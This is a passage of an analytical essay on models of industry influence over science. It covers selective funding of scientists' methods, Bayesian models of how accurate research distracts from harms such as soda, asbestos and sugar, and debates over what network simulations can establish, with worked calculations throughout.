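| Spread of methods (standard deviation) | Scientists whose method makes the drug look better than no treatment | Scientists who qualify for funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | fewer than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 27% |
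| 0.10 | 36% | 38% |

A community of 20 scientists almost never includes anyone worth funding when the spread is 0.01, but it includes five or six on average when the spread is 0.05.

Larger studies were the best protection against selective sharing, but they do not help here, because a biased method is off by the same amount at any sample size. If a method records successes in 51% of patients when the true figure is 45%, a study of 100 patients will show more successes than failures a little over half the time, and a study of 10,000 will do so about 98% of the time. Funding bigger trials therefore makes the wrong answer look more certain. Reading every study and counting each one once does not help a policy maker either, because the funder has changed the mix of studies that exist.

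Weatherall and colleagues expect selective funding and selective sharing to reinforce each other, since funding adds favourable studies to the literature and a company can then publicise them. They also stress that the selected methods need not be bad. The scientists may simply work on questions whose answers suit the company.

Biologists use the same rule of replacement, which they call the Moran process, to study how traits spread through small populations. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) applies it to labs that differ in how risky their chosen projects are. Scientific habits can spread this way whether or not anyone intends it, and a company influences the process by changing which habits are rewarded.

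In real communities the effect may work through prestige as well as training. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how funding leads to publications and publications to promotion, so funded scientists can come to set the standards for others. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines how selectively firms invest in particular researchers and finds that industry-linked research leans towards certain topics. This is weaker evidence of the effect than a lean towards certain methods would be, since companies might fund a topic because it is useful to them, without favouring a particular answer.

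### A funder who has to find out whom to pay

The funder in these simulations knows every scientist's success rate from the start. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that no company could know this, since even the scientists don't, and they suspected that this knowledge made the funder so effective. They built a model in which the funder has to learn the success rates by trial and error.

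The simulation has 100 scientists, all testing a hypothesis that is true and bad for the company. Each has a fixed probability of confirming it, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. In each of 400 rounds, the funder decides whether to fund each scientist, and only funded scientists do a study. The funder becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if her conclusion suits the company, and less likely if it doesn't. It learns nothing about scientists it did not fund.

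All the scientists see all the results. Each scientist starts with two random numbers between 0 and 1,000, which act as counts of earlier evidence for and against the hypothesis. Every new study adds one to the appropriate count, and a scientist believes whichever side has the larger count.

When the company was the only funder, scientists moved away from the true hypothesis. In many runs the company kept them from ever agreeing on it, and when their methods varied widely, it led them to agree on the false one. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had not expected a funder without prior knowledge to do so well. They conclude that their model corroborates Holman and Bruner's.

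Some of their choices make that conclusion less secure. The funder keeps a running estimate of how rewarding it is to pay each scientist, and revises it by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next step − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, set at 0.5, is the weight on future rewards. The learning rate normally lies between 0 and 1, so that each new result moves the estimate part of the way towards it and the estimate gradually averages over the past. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto set it at 1.05, which gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − 1.05, or −0.05. A good record counts very slightly against a scientist, except through its effect on the term for future rewards. The funder therefore reacts mostly to recent results, although the model was meant to let it discover each scientist's long-run rate.

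The funder also makes half its choices at random. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto explain that without some randomness it would keep funding the scientists whose early results happened to please it and never try the others. But half is a lot, and the random choices continue to the last round, when a real company would have stopped experimenting.

Both choices probably make the funder less effective. Suppose it correctly identified every scientist whose studies favour it more often than not, and that a random choice means a coin toss. It would then pay each favourable scientist in 75% of rounds and each of the others in 25%. With a spread of methods of 0.05, about 53% of the published studies would still support the truth, and the spread would have to reach about 0.11 before most of them favoured the funder. If the funder remembered only each scientist's latest result, the spread would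 have to reach about 0.22. A funder that identified the favourable scientists correctly and made no random choices would pay only about 16 of the 100 at a spread of 0.05, and about 53% of the studies would support the false hypothesis. So a funder that learned better should do more harm than the simulated one. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that the learning rate seems to affect only how quickly the model settles, though they say the settings need more exploration. This simplified calculation suggests that the funder's memory matters more than that.

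The newer model also favours the funder by letting it pay for as many scientists as it likes. In the runs where it acts alone, no research happens without its money, so it can prevent independent work by not funding it. Holman and Bruner's unfunded scientists keep running 50 to 100 trials each, so their funder has to outgrow that independent work. The scientists in the newer model also never retire or train anybody. The model shows that a company can learn whom to pay, but not that a company that starts out ignorant could spread a method through a community with other sources of income. In both models, another source of money changes the outcome, for better or worse depending on how it chooses recipients.

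### Whether varied methods are a weakness

Philosophers of science such as Helen Longino have argued that a community with many points of view is more objective, because its members notice each other's hidden assumptions. Both models seem to conflict with this, since communities with more varied methods did worse and were easier to manipulate. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto do not dispute that diversity is good for science, but they argue that companies can exploit it.

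Even that conclusion depends on how diversity is defined in the models. Each scientist in them has a fixed bias that nobody discovers. She pools her colleagues' results with her own as if they had all measured the same thing, and she never asks why a colleague keeps getting a different answer. The simulations therefore show what happens to a diverse community without criticism. They don't test Longino's claim about criticism, which concerns communities whose members do ask such questions.

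Cardiologists disagreed about how to measure the heart drugs' success, which helped the companies but also helped expose the error. The companies could not have found a Morganroth to fund if everyone had insisted on counting deaths. But if everyone had counted suppressed heartbeats, nobody would have run CAST, which counted deaths, as Lown's group had done years before. Many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in the trial, which suggests that they had sincerely believed in the drugs and were willing to find out that they were wrong.

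### When the funder believes in the method

The companies may have been sincere too. Lown thought that extra beats could lead to cardiac arrest, and several decades of research supported him. A company that accepted his theory would have had an honest reason to fund people who measured the suppression of those beats, just as an AI company may believe in the safety methods that it pays outsiders to study. It is not obvious that such a company is steering anyone.

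Neither model represents the funder's beliefs. The funder pays scientists whose methods favour the drug, and this misleads the community to the same degree whether the funder is cynical or believes in the drug. If industrial selection means a way of distributing money and its effect on a field, a sincere company can practise it. A charity with no product to sell could do the same harm by backing a favourite theory of a disease.

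Motive matters more for deciding what, if anything, the funder did wrong. Leefmann treats sponsorship bias as a failure of knowledge partly caused by a practical interest, so the charity's case would fall outside it. He considers the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger's proposal that biased research goes wrong when researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. The heart-drug researchers are hard to fault on that basis, because their data did show that the drugs suppressed extra beats, and the expert panel and the FDA accepted suppression at the time as sufficient evidence that a drug worked.

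Leefmann concludes that the fault lies in how the profession came to adopt that standard. The conference gave the impression that experts agreed when they did not, which he calls manufactured certainty. The drug companies made an open question look settled, whereas the tobacco industry spent its money casting doubt on established findings.

How a company treats a favoured scientist who reports bad news gives some indication of its motive. Winkle received industry money until he reported the danger, and a company that only wanted to know whether its drugs worked had good reason to keep funding him. The company may have stopped because his new studies were slower and more expensive and other researchers still used the method it trusted, but the people who objected to the cost of counting deaths stood to sell more drugs if nobody counted them. An internal memo from 3M, which made flecainide,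 also described a narrower label as "most detrimental to our market success", though the memo concerned sales and does not show what the company believed about the science.

The same funding rule can also lead a field to the truth. If the drugs had saved lives, the companies would still have had reason to pay Morganroth, and cardiologists would have been right to follow him. But their evidence would have been no better, because the suppression of irregular heartbeats would have looked just as encouraging either way. Cardiologists needed a trial that counted deaths to learn whether the drugs saved lives.

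## Accurate research that distracts from a harm

The makers of the heart drugs misled cardiologists by backing a measure that made dangerous drugs look good. A company can also mislead people with accurate research. Coca-Cola has spent decades funding and sharing research on the health benefits of exercise, especially its effects on weight and diet-related disease. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published a report on the company's influence over the science of sugar, obesity and exercise. O'Connor and Freeborn point out that the scientists who objected worried that good research on exercise would shift the blame for obesity from soda to inactivity, and did not allege fraud or bad research.

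O'Connor and Freeborn distinguish three types of industrial distraction, in which the audience misjudges the causes of a harm, the remedies for it, or the effects of a policy against it. They analyse each type with a Bayesian causal model to show that distraction can mislead even people who reason perfectly.

### How one cause explains away another

A Bayesian causal model has variables, which stand for things that may or may not be true, and arrows, which run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

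In O'Connor and Freeborn's small example, one arrow runs from a high pollen count to a bout of sneezing and another from a cold to the same bout of sneezing. The chance of sneezing is 10% with neither cause, 80% with one and 90% with both. A woman thinks each cause has a probability of 0.5, whether or not the other is present. That makes the four combinations equally likely. If she starts sneezing, her credence that she has a cold becomes

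(0.8 + 0.9) ÷ (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.65

Then she hears that the pollen count is high. Only two combinations remain, and her credence in a cold drops to 0.9 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.53. Pollen does not prevent colds, but it accounts for the sneezing, so the sneezing is no longer much evidence of a cold. Statisticians call this explaining away. If she did not know whether she would sneeze that day, learning the pollen count would not change her credence in a cold.

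### Coca-Cola and exercise

The Coca-Cola case has the same diagram, with one arrow from sugary drinks to obesity and one from inactivity to obesity. O'Connor and Freeborn imagine someone who is 60% sure that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% sure that inactivity does. With the same table as before, learning that obesity is rising raises her confidence that sugary drinks are a cause to 77%. When research then convinces her that inactivity is a cause, her confidence about sugary drinks falls to 63%, close to where she began.

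They also model a change in how strong she thinks each cause is. She starts out 80% sure that a population drinks a lot of soda and 80% sure that it is inactive, which gives a 0.836 chance that obesity rises. Research on exercise then persuades her that inactivity matters more. She raises the chance of obesity from 0.8 to 0.9 for inactivity alone and from 0.9 to 0.95 for both causes together. If she still thinks that obesity is as likely overall, her figure for soda alone, x, has to satisfy

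0.04 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.16 × x = 0.836

which makes x 0.5, down from 0.8. On her old figures, heavy soda drinking raised the chance of obesity by 22 percentage points on average. On the new ones it raises it by 12, which weakens the case for regulating soda, although she has read nothing about soda.

Her reasoning is consistent, but it assumes the overall chance of obesity stays fixed. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no single answer unless they fix most of her other beliefs. This makes sense if she had only guessed at soda's effect from the rise in obesity. But if she had read studies comparing people who drink soda with people who don't, research on exercise would give her little reason to change her estimate of soda's effect, and she should revise the overall chance of obesity instead. Such studies exist, and they link soda to weight gain, diabetes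 and heart disease. A soda company therefore gains most from people who know that obesity is rising but have not seen the evidence on soda.

Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of researchers who promoted the idea that exercise is the best way to lose weight. The company also publicised exercise research that it had not paid for and promoted the careers of academics who already agreed with the message, so this is also a case of industrial selection. Research on exercise alone cannot support the network's message, because a study may accurately show that exercise helps people lose weight without showing that it helps more than giving up soda.

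O'Connor and Freeborn admit that it can be hard to tell whether such work is propaganda or normal science. They call the network a front group in their preprint and a research group in the published paper.

### Asbestos and cigarettes

The tobacco industry did the same with asbestos. Wilhelm Hueper, who ran environmental cancer research at the US National Cancer Institute, was a persistent critic of asbestos. *Wilhelm C Hueper*, a page on the activist wiki SourceWatch, traces his warnings to the 1940s, about thirty years before the US government adopted an asbestos standard.

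Hueper also thought that smoking was a minor cause of lung cancer. He told a meeting of engineers that the rise in the disease matched the spread of industrial carcinogens and exhaust fumes better than it matched the rise in smoking. TIME reported that he conceded much of his evidence was circumstantial and gave smoking a "definite, while lesser" role. In June 1955, *Causes of Lung Cancer* in the newspaper Press quoted him on the "defects and inconsistencies" in the medical evidence against cigarettes.

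The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the cigarette companies had set up the year before, heard about one of Hueper's talks. He agreed to let it promote his work, according to a passage from Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* quoted in the blog post *Who's in the Doubt Industry?* (2015). So the industry's support for Hueper began as publicity for an independent scientist. SourceWatch reproduces an industry audit from February 1971 that lists a $2,000 consultant's payment to him. SourceWatch calls him a secret lobbyist, but one payment doesn't establish that. Tobacco companies also paid for research on the dangers of asbestos, according to O'Connor and Weatherall's (2019) article about their book *The Misinformation Age*.

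Hueper may have had his own reasons for playing down smoking. He often testified in court that asbestos had made patients ill, and Shortform's *The Tobacco Industry*, a summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, notes that lawyers in such cases sometimes blamed the patient's smoking. The tobacco and asbestos industries could each use the other's product to distract from the harm done by their own.

Hueper was right about asbestos but wrong about smoking. If someone learns that he was right about asbestos, how much less confident should she be that smoking caused a particular cancer?

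Suppose that a heavy smoker has lung cancer, and that smoking multiplies the risk of the disease by 10. Nine in ten lung cancers among such smokers would not have happened without the smoking, so an observer is 90% confident that smoking is to blame for his. She then learns that he worked as an insulation installer. *Global Epidemiology of Lung Cancer* cites a study of 2,377 North American insulators in which asbestos exposure was associated with 3.6 times the usual rate of lung cancer. Her conclusion should depend on how the two risks combine. The table sets the risk for someone with neither exposure at 1.

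| How the risks combine | Smoking only | Asbestos only | Both | Credence that smoking is to blame if the patient had both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extra risks add up | 10 | 3.6 | 12.6 | (12.6 − 3.6) ÷ 12.6 ≈ 0.71 |
| The risks multiply | 10 | 3.6 | 36 | (36 − 3.6) ÷ 36 = 0.90 |

She is right to lower her credence to 0.71 if the extra risks add up, but she should not lower it at all if they multiply. In that case, the probability that asbestos is also to blame is (36 − 10) ÷ 36, or 0.72. This probability and her credence sum to more than 1 because many of these cancers needed both causes.

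The medical evidence favours a multiplicative effect of asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risk, as described in *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases*. Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, conclude that the fibres and the smoke act together to cause the disease. Finding asbestos in a smoker's lungs is therefore weak evidence that cigarettes did not contribute to the cancer.

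This also limits O'Connor and Freeborn's argument. They write that explaining away will occur if two independent causes are the only possible ones and each makes the harm more likely. Smoking and asbestos could meet those conditions and still not explain each other away. The exact condition, given in their footnote, is stricter and requires the second cause to multiply the risk by less when the first is present than when it is absent. When the risks multiply, the factor is 3.6 in both cases, so the condition is not met.

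Most people who hear that asbestos causes lung cancer think about lung cancer in general, not about insulation workers, so the share of all cases that asbestos causes matters most. *The role of pathologists* attributes around 4% of lung carcinomas to asbestos. If a reader believes that smoking causes 85% of lung cancers, the asbestos cases can lower that figure by at most 4 points, to 81%, and by less if some of those patients also smoked. But if years of pamphlets, news stories and expert witnesses lead her to think that asbestos causes 30% of lung cancers, and she subtracts all of these from smoking's share, it falls to 55%. Every study she heard about may have been accurate, but she judged the amount of disease by the amount of publicity. O'Connor and Freeborn note that people tend to believe a claim more strongly each time they hear it, so real audiences may be easier to distract than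 the perfect reasoners in the models.

### Remedies that excuse the product

A company can also admit that its product does harm and point to a way to prevent it. The sugar industry promoted research into enzymes that would break up dental plaque and into a vaccine against tooth decay, and tobacco companies sold filtered cigarettes as healthier.

The diagram has one arrow from sugar to tooth decay and another from the vaccine to tooth decay, but the vaccine works by weakening sugar's effect. In O'Connor and Freeborn's table, if sugar causes decay, the chance that tooth decay rises is 90% without a vaccine and 20% with one. If sugar is harmless, the chance is 10%. Someone starts with credence 0.6 that sugar is harmful and 0.1 that an effective vaccine exists. When she learns that decay is rising, her credence that sugar is harmful goes up to 0.93. If she then comes to believe that the vaccine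 exists, it drops to 0.75, because with a vaccine, sugar would do too little damage to explain much decay.

The larger effect is on how likely she thinks decay is to rise. If she is certain that sugar is harmful but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the vaccine exists, she puts the probability of a rise at 0.83. If she is also certain that the vaccine exists, the probability drops to 0.2, and she has little reason to support limits on sugar.

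Both inferences are rational, but the vaccine does not exist. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this form of distraction typically needs false claims, because a remedy that worked would need no propaganda. But a company would have good reason to advertise a remedy that worked. The research itself can also be accurate. Scientists can truthfully report that they are working on a vaccine, and the audience makes the mistake if it assumes that the vaccine will arrive. O'Connor and Freeborn treat carbon capture as such a case. It might one day greatly reduce the harm from fossil fuels, but companies invoke it now to influence policy.

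Research on a remedy distracts from a harm most effectively when combined with research on a rival cause. O'Connor and Freeborn include both in one model, which fits the tobacco industry's use of filters as a remedy and asbestos as a rival cause. With their numbers, seeing the harm raises a person's credence that the product is a cause from 0.6 to 0.76. Believing in the remedy lowers it to 0.63 and raises her credence in the rival cause from 0.54 to 0.77. If she then becomes certain of the rival cause, her credence that the product is a cause returns to exactly 0.6, so she no longer treats the harm as evidence against the product.

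### What a policy would do

A company that can no longer plausibly deny a harm, or the benefits of regulating it, can draw attention to the costs of regulation. O'Connor and Freeborn's main example is wind power. Scientists have real concerns about how offshore wind farms affect whales and have published studies on this. American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have used whale deaths to argue against the farms, and others have done the same with bird deaths.

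Here the arrows run from wind power to two effects, less global warming and harm to birds. Evidence about birds changes the balance of good and bad but not what people believe about the climate, so nothing is explained away. O'Connor and Freeborn give the climate benefit a value of +1 and a probability of 0.8, and the harm to birds a value of −1 and a probability of 0.5, so wind power scores 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. If new studies raise the probability of harm to birds to 0.9, the score falls to −0.1.

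Someone who learns that a policy does real harm should think less of it, but a policy with a negative score is still the better choice if the alternative scores lower. In O'Connor and Freeborn's table, the climate benefit has a probability of 0.2 without wind power and the harm to birds has a probability of 0.5, which gives a score of −0.3. Wind power scores 0.2 higher, and the gap would be wider if the table reflected the evidence they cite that fossil fuels harm birds much more than turbines do. So in this model, accurate news about birds leads a rational person to the wrong decision only if she compares wind farms with a world where nothing else kills birds.

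### Why the complete record does not help

A tobacco company can distract people from the harms of smoking by publicising accurate research on asbestos. Someone who tracked down every asbestos study might find nothing missing or false, because the company chose which question to publicise rather than which answers. In selective sharing, by contrast, a company publicises the results on a single question that are wrong by chance. Larger studies protect people from selective sharing, but a larger asbestos study would only make the distraction more convincing.

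The historian Robert Proctor writes in The MIT Press Reader's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda* that the successor to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee funded work on carpet fumes, radon, workplace hazards and inherited risk, among other topics. Each topic was respectable, and Proctor argues that the bias is visible only in the whole collection. Some of the science that the industry funded as a distraction was outstanding, and Proctor (2014), in *Cigarette Disinformation*, credits it with ten Nobel prizes.

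But all research draws attention away from something. A scientist who studies exercise is not studying soda, and nobody thinks she is deceiving the public. If her findings are accurate, people who hear them should understand obesity better.

O'Connor and Freeborn reply that companies share accurate findings in the wrong proportions, so the audience hears too much about one cause and too little about another. They add that companies try to prevent effective policy by picking causes the public isn't yet thinking about, where accurate information will do most to lower belief that the companies' own product is harmful. They also say that companies can use false claims in the same way and that the media often exaggerate results. These last two points are true but don't answer the objection, which is about accurate research.

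The models cannot settle the matter because they show which way beliefs move, not how harmful soda is. The woman in the exercise example lowered her figure for soda from 0.8 to 0.5. The research on exercise corrected her mistake if the true figure is 0.5 and misled her if it is 0.8. The reply about proportions is therefore the important one, and it needs evidence from outside the model about how much harm each cause does.

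The reply about motive does less to explain why people end up with false beliefs, since a sincere funder can mislead them as much as a cynical one, as in industrial selection. O'Connor and Freeborn themselves observe that scientists' values, journalists' incentives and social-media algorithms also determine which causes people hear about, and can distort their beliefs without anyone intending it.

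## What the simulations can establish

Like the causal models of distraction, the simulations of selective sharing and industrial selection can't settle questions about the real world by themselves. They show what a company could do to simulated scientists and policy makers, and it takes a further argument to conclude that companies did the same to real ones. For the tobacco industry, the argument runs:

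1. In the model, a propagandist who passes on real but selected results can make policy makers almost certain of something false.
2. The tobacco case resembles the model in the features that produce this result.
3. So selective sharing probably helped to keep the public mistaken about smoking.

The results within the model are secure, since anyone can rerun the simulation or add up the net successes by hand. Most of the disagreement is about how closely the model resembles real scientific communities.

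### What history adds

Weatherall and colleagues built their model because the historical record leaves it unclear whether the tobacco industry's campaign delayed regulation. Oreskes and Conway documented the campaign and the public's long uncertainty. But smoking was part of ordinary life, even for doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians, so regulation might have come just as slowly without the campaign. Historians can't rerun the 1950s to find out, but a modeller can run the same community with and without a propagandist. Zollman points out that experimenters would find it difficult to alter the social ties of a thousand people, and impossible at the scale of online social media.

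Weatherall and colleagues use the records to show that the industry used the strategy, and the model to show what difference the strategy makes. They accept that a model alone cannot establish what happened, but argue that the model and the history together give strong reasons to think the campaign was an important cause of the delay in regulation.

The model leaves out other possible causes of slow tobacco regulation, such as policy makers' own smoking and contributions to their election campaigns. It therefore shows what a propagandist does when nothing else is slowing people down. To find out whether regulation would have been slow anyway, a modeller would have to add the other causes and then remove the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues do not claim that the causes they model are the only relevant ones.

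The size of the effect also matters, because the propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance. If half of people without lung cancer smoke, and smoking multiplies the risk of the disease by ten, about 91% of lung cancer patients smoke. A researcher who compares 20 patients with 20 other people will then find fewer smokers among the patients only about once in 2,000 studies. If smoking only doubled the risk, about one such study in ten would give a misleading result. In the model, with a cure rate of 55%, a ten-patient study gives a misleading result 26% of the time.

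So chance could have given the companies plenty of material on smoking's weaker effects, but very little on lung cancer. For lung cancer they needed other material, such as Hueper's work on asbestos. The campaign may still have delayed regulation, but chance results probably explain less of its success than they do in the model.

### Possible, potential and actual explanations

Philosophers distinguish explanations of how something happened from explanations of how it could have happened. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja trace the view that network simulations provide the second, "how-possibly" kind to Rosenstock and colleagues. They argue that this view does not adequately defend the models.

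Frey and Šešelja borrow a caricature from Paul Pfleiderer, who imagined a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and job loss. The model implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. It describes a possibility, but we learn nothing about alcohol from it. Frey and Šešelja conclude that a possibility is useful only if it helps us work out what would change if some real factor were different.

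Weatherall and colleagues also reject the "how-possibly" label for their main claims. They call their explanation "how-potentially", meaning that the model is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. So both sides think a bare possibility is worth little, but they disagree about what to add. Weatherall and colleagues add historical evidence, while Frey and Šešelja want modellers to test the model itself by varying its parameter values, ideally within ranges taken from data, and replacing unrealistic assumptions with realistic ones. If the result disappears when an assumption is replaced, that assumption was producing it.

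Historical evidence strongly supports the tobacco model's assumption that the industry picked out favourable studies and sent them to doctors and journalists. It gives less support to the model's assumptions about how those readers weighed the studies, so Frey and Šešelja's tests are most needed there.

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, shows what such tests can achieve. She calls an untested explanation "epistemically opaque" because we know that one thing could cause another but not under what conditions. Zollman's finding that communication can harm scientists began this way, but after years of testing by several groups, she can list conditions for it: the problem must be hard, nothing else can be maintaining a variety of theories, and work on one theory must teach scientists nothing about its rival. The tests she reviews concern communication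 among scientists, and none includes a propagandist. The main checks on the propaganda result are those Weatherall and colleagues ran themselves. They varied the numbers, stopped policy makers from counting studies twice, and changed which scientists the policy makers followed.

### Fitting a model to a historical case

Frey and Šešelja tried to fit a simulation to the history of research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In the 1950s, the gastroenterologist Palmer published a large study that found no bacteria in the human stomach. His method was faulty, but researchers dropped the bacterial theory. Some thirty years later, Warren and Marshall discovered the bacterium now known to be the major cause of ulcers. Zollman had suggested that the community would have done better if Palmer's result had spread less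 widely.

In Frey and Šešelja's simulation, the two theories start with almost equal success rates. The better one slowly improves and the worse one declines, since antibiotics now cure about 90% of ulcers and antacids less than 30%. Every community finds the truth eventually, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long each one stayed wrong. They kept only runs in which both theories had supporters at the start, as both did in reality. They left out the version in which scientists treat nearly equal theories as equally good, because those communities never agreed on the wrong theory, as the real community did.

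In the remaining versions, scientists in a sparse network spent less time agreeing on the wrong theory than scientists in a complete one, which supports Zollman's suggestion. But making scientists slower to abandon a theory could help more than changing the network.

Weatherall and colleagues did not fit their model to tobacco. They chose their parameter values partly so that the simulations would finish in a reasonable time. Nobody yet knows which of their settings, if any, describes American doctors and legislators in 1954.

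### Changing the assumptions

Five assumptions carry most of the weight in the propaganda models. Some researchers have relaxed them, though often in communities without a propagandist.

The simulated policy maker takes results at face value, without accounting for why a particular study reached her. In an earlier model by Holman and Bruner, scientists could ignore results that looked too unlikely. Weatherall and colleagues report that this worked better when studies were large, because a biased source then stood out. They leave suspicious policy makers to future work and warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can permanently divide a community.

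Real people also respond to more than the results. Ferrari and colleagues cite evidence that citizens react differently to findings when they think scientists disagree. Policy makers in the model don't react to disagreement itself. The tobacco industry wanted to create the appearance of disagreement, so the model may understate what the industry achieved.

**A funder with one fixed aim.** The propagandist always wants the same conclusion and never passes on anything against it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto changed what the funder knows, but not what it wants. A simple calculation shows that a less ruthless company could publish a good deal of unwelcome evidence and still mislead. Suppose it runs ten-patient studies of a treatment that cures 55% of patients, and publishes every study in which the treatment does badly. For each study the company runs, these unfavorable results subtract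 an average of 0.79 net successes (successes minus failures), while the favorable results would add 1.79 if it published them all. The published record will therefore point the wrong way on average, showing more failures than successes, as long as the company publishes fewer than 44% of the favorable studies.

A competitor with the opposite interest would change the outcome more. If it reached the same audience and published everything the first company withheld, the audience would have the complete record.

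Weatherall and colleagues' policy maker knows that the new treatment cures either 55% or 45% of patients. Suppose she instead considers every rate from 0 to 100%, as the scientists do in Zollman's 2010 version. In the long run she will settle on the average cure rate in the results she sees. In the earlier example, with 20 scientists running ten-patient studies, that average counts repeated studies twice.

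| Scientists she follows | Cure rate she settles on | Treatment she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 48% | old |
| 20 | about 51% | new |

The same side still wins, but the policy maker who follows everyone now thinks the new treatment is better by less than one percentage point, when the true difference is five points. More evidence of the same kind will not correct her estimate. A regulator might similarly accept that a product is harmful but think the harm too small to act on. Mohseni and colleagues found the same kind of lasting error among readers of balanced news.

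Others have simulated scientists searching among many possible approaches. Šešelja reports that in several of these models, closely connected groups settled on one approach too quickly when the problem was complex, which agrees with Zollman's result.

Simulations that treat results as simple counts leave out scientists' arguments about whether a study was sound and what it means. In a simulation by Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer, each theory consists of arguments that later studies can attack or defend. More communication helped under a variety of conditions. It lets scientists who work on one theory learn about its rival, and those who have read only part of the literature may miss the studies that expose a mistake. The second finding suggests that a selective record would also do damage when scientists argue over studies, though nobody in this simulation selects the record.

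Experiments with people have not settled which picture is closer to reality. Šešelja describes two in which loosely connected groups solved problems better than more connected ones. In a third, participants could keep searching for better solutions on their own, and the more connected groups did better.

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja partly relaxed the assumption that there is a true answer that tests can reveal. They introduced changing success rates, which they later applied to ulcers, and ran each version 10,000 times with communities of 4 to 11 scientists. Zollman's sparse network lost its advantage when scientists switched only after the rival theory had looked better for ten rounds, or when they ignored small differences between theories.

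The simulations did not include a propagandist, but one would gradually run out of studies to share in such a community. As the better theory improves, fewer studies go against it by chance. A company could then delay agreement but not prevent it permanently.

Like all of these models, their simulation still contains a better theory, because the modeller could not count mistakes without one. Real disputes are sometimes about what to measure. The cardiologists who counted suppressed heartbeats answered their own question correctly, so they would have counted as successful in a model that scored them on that question.

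### Recent criticism

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock and colleagues, argues that only robust simulation results should inform advice to real communities. Python simulations on jweisber, a blog on simulated networks, have since reproduced some of their results. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared network density with community size, the strength of scientists' initial beliefs, ways of learning and weak ties between groups. They found that reducing connections is only one of several ways to stop a community from agreeing too early.

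By this standard, Weatherall and colleagues' advice to consult more scientists does well, since it helped at every setting they tried. Their advice to run larger studies is less secure, because larger studies do not help against a funder who selects biased methods.

Pesonen argued in 2024 that these simulations are mainly useful for helping researchers develop concepts, form hypotheses and communicate, and that they should not be judged on how accurately they represent the world. The propaganda models have clearly been useful in this way, since "selective sharing" and "industrial selection" name practices that investigators can look for in company records, whether or not the simulated numbers are right. But this defence does not support the claim that the tobacco campaign caused the delay, which needs a model that resembles the case.

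The newest objection concerns how the simulations represent each scientist's beliefs. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin 2026) draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that an accepted theory's failures often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible rival. The paper's "pluralist" agents keep a separate set of beliefs within each theory, along with a degree of support for each theory. Its "monist" agents have a single set of estimates and adjust it as evidence arrives.

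One study simulated the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. The phlogiston theory predicted that a burning material would become lighter because it released a substance, while the oxygen theory predicted that it would become heavier because it took up oxygen. In one experiment, eight agents observed only the gas that burning took up and eight observed only the change in weight. The evidence as a whole favoured oxygen. When agents shared what they thought each theory predicted but not which theory they favoured, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the weight observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups chose oxygen.

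In another experiment, the evidence first favoured phlogiston and then oxygen. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly and twenty saw it only faintly. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared their preferences, but not within 600 rounds without preference sharing. They switched even more slowly when agents shared only predictions than when agents did not communicate.

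Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models need pluralist agents. The limits they list make this conclusion hard to apply to propaganda. They supplied both theories in advance, and their agents never choose experiments or report results selectively. They also did not test whether it helps to keep a theory that currently looks wrong, an idea central to Feyerabend's case for pluralism.

The objection also fits the propaganda models imperfectly. A policy maker who divides her credence between a cure rate of 55% and one of 45% considers two rival hypotheses and gives each a degree of support. She is therefore not a monist in Hallgren and colleagues' sense, although her hypotheses are much simpler than theories of burning.

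Their result about shared preferences matters more, because real policy makers mostly hear verdicts, such as a statement that experts agree or that the question remains open. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists and the propagandist pass on only data. If verdicts move people who have little evidence of their own, a company might gain more by publicising a few dissenting experts than by circulating their studies. No one has yet tested this by adding a propagandist to a model in which agents share preferences.

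## What the tobacco, lead, sugar and fossil-fuel records show

Much of what historians know about company research programmes comes from letters, memos and laboratory reports that lawsuits forced companies to hand over. These files often show what a company's own scientists had told it before it spoke to the public, which the simulations leave out. They need some caution, since lawyers sue the companies they think they can beat and quote the memos that sound worst. Tobacco has by far the fullest record.

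### Tobacco

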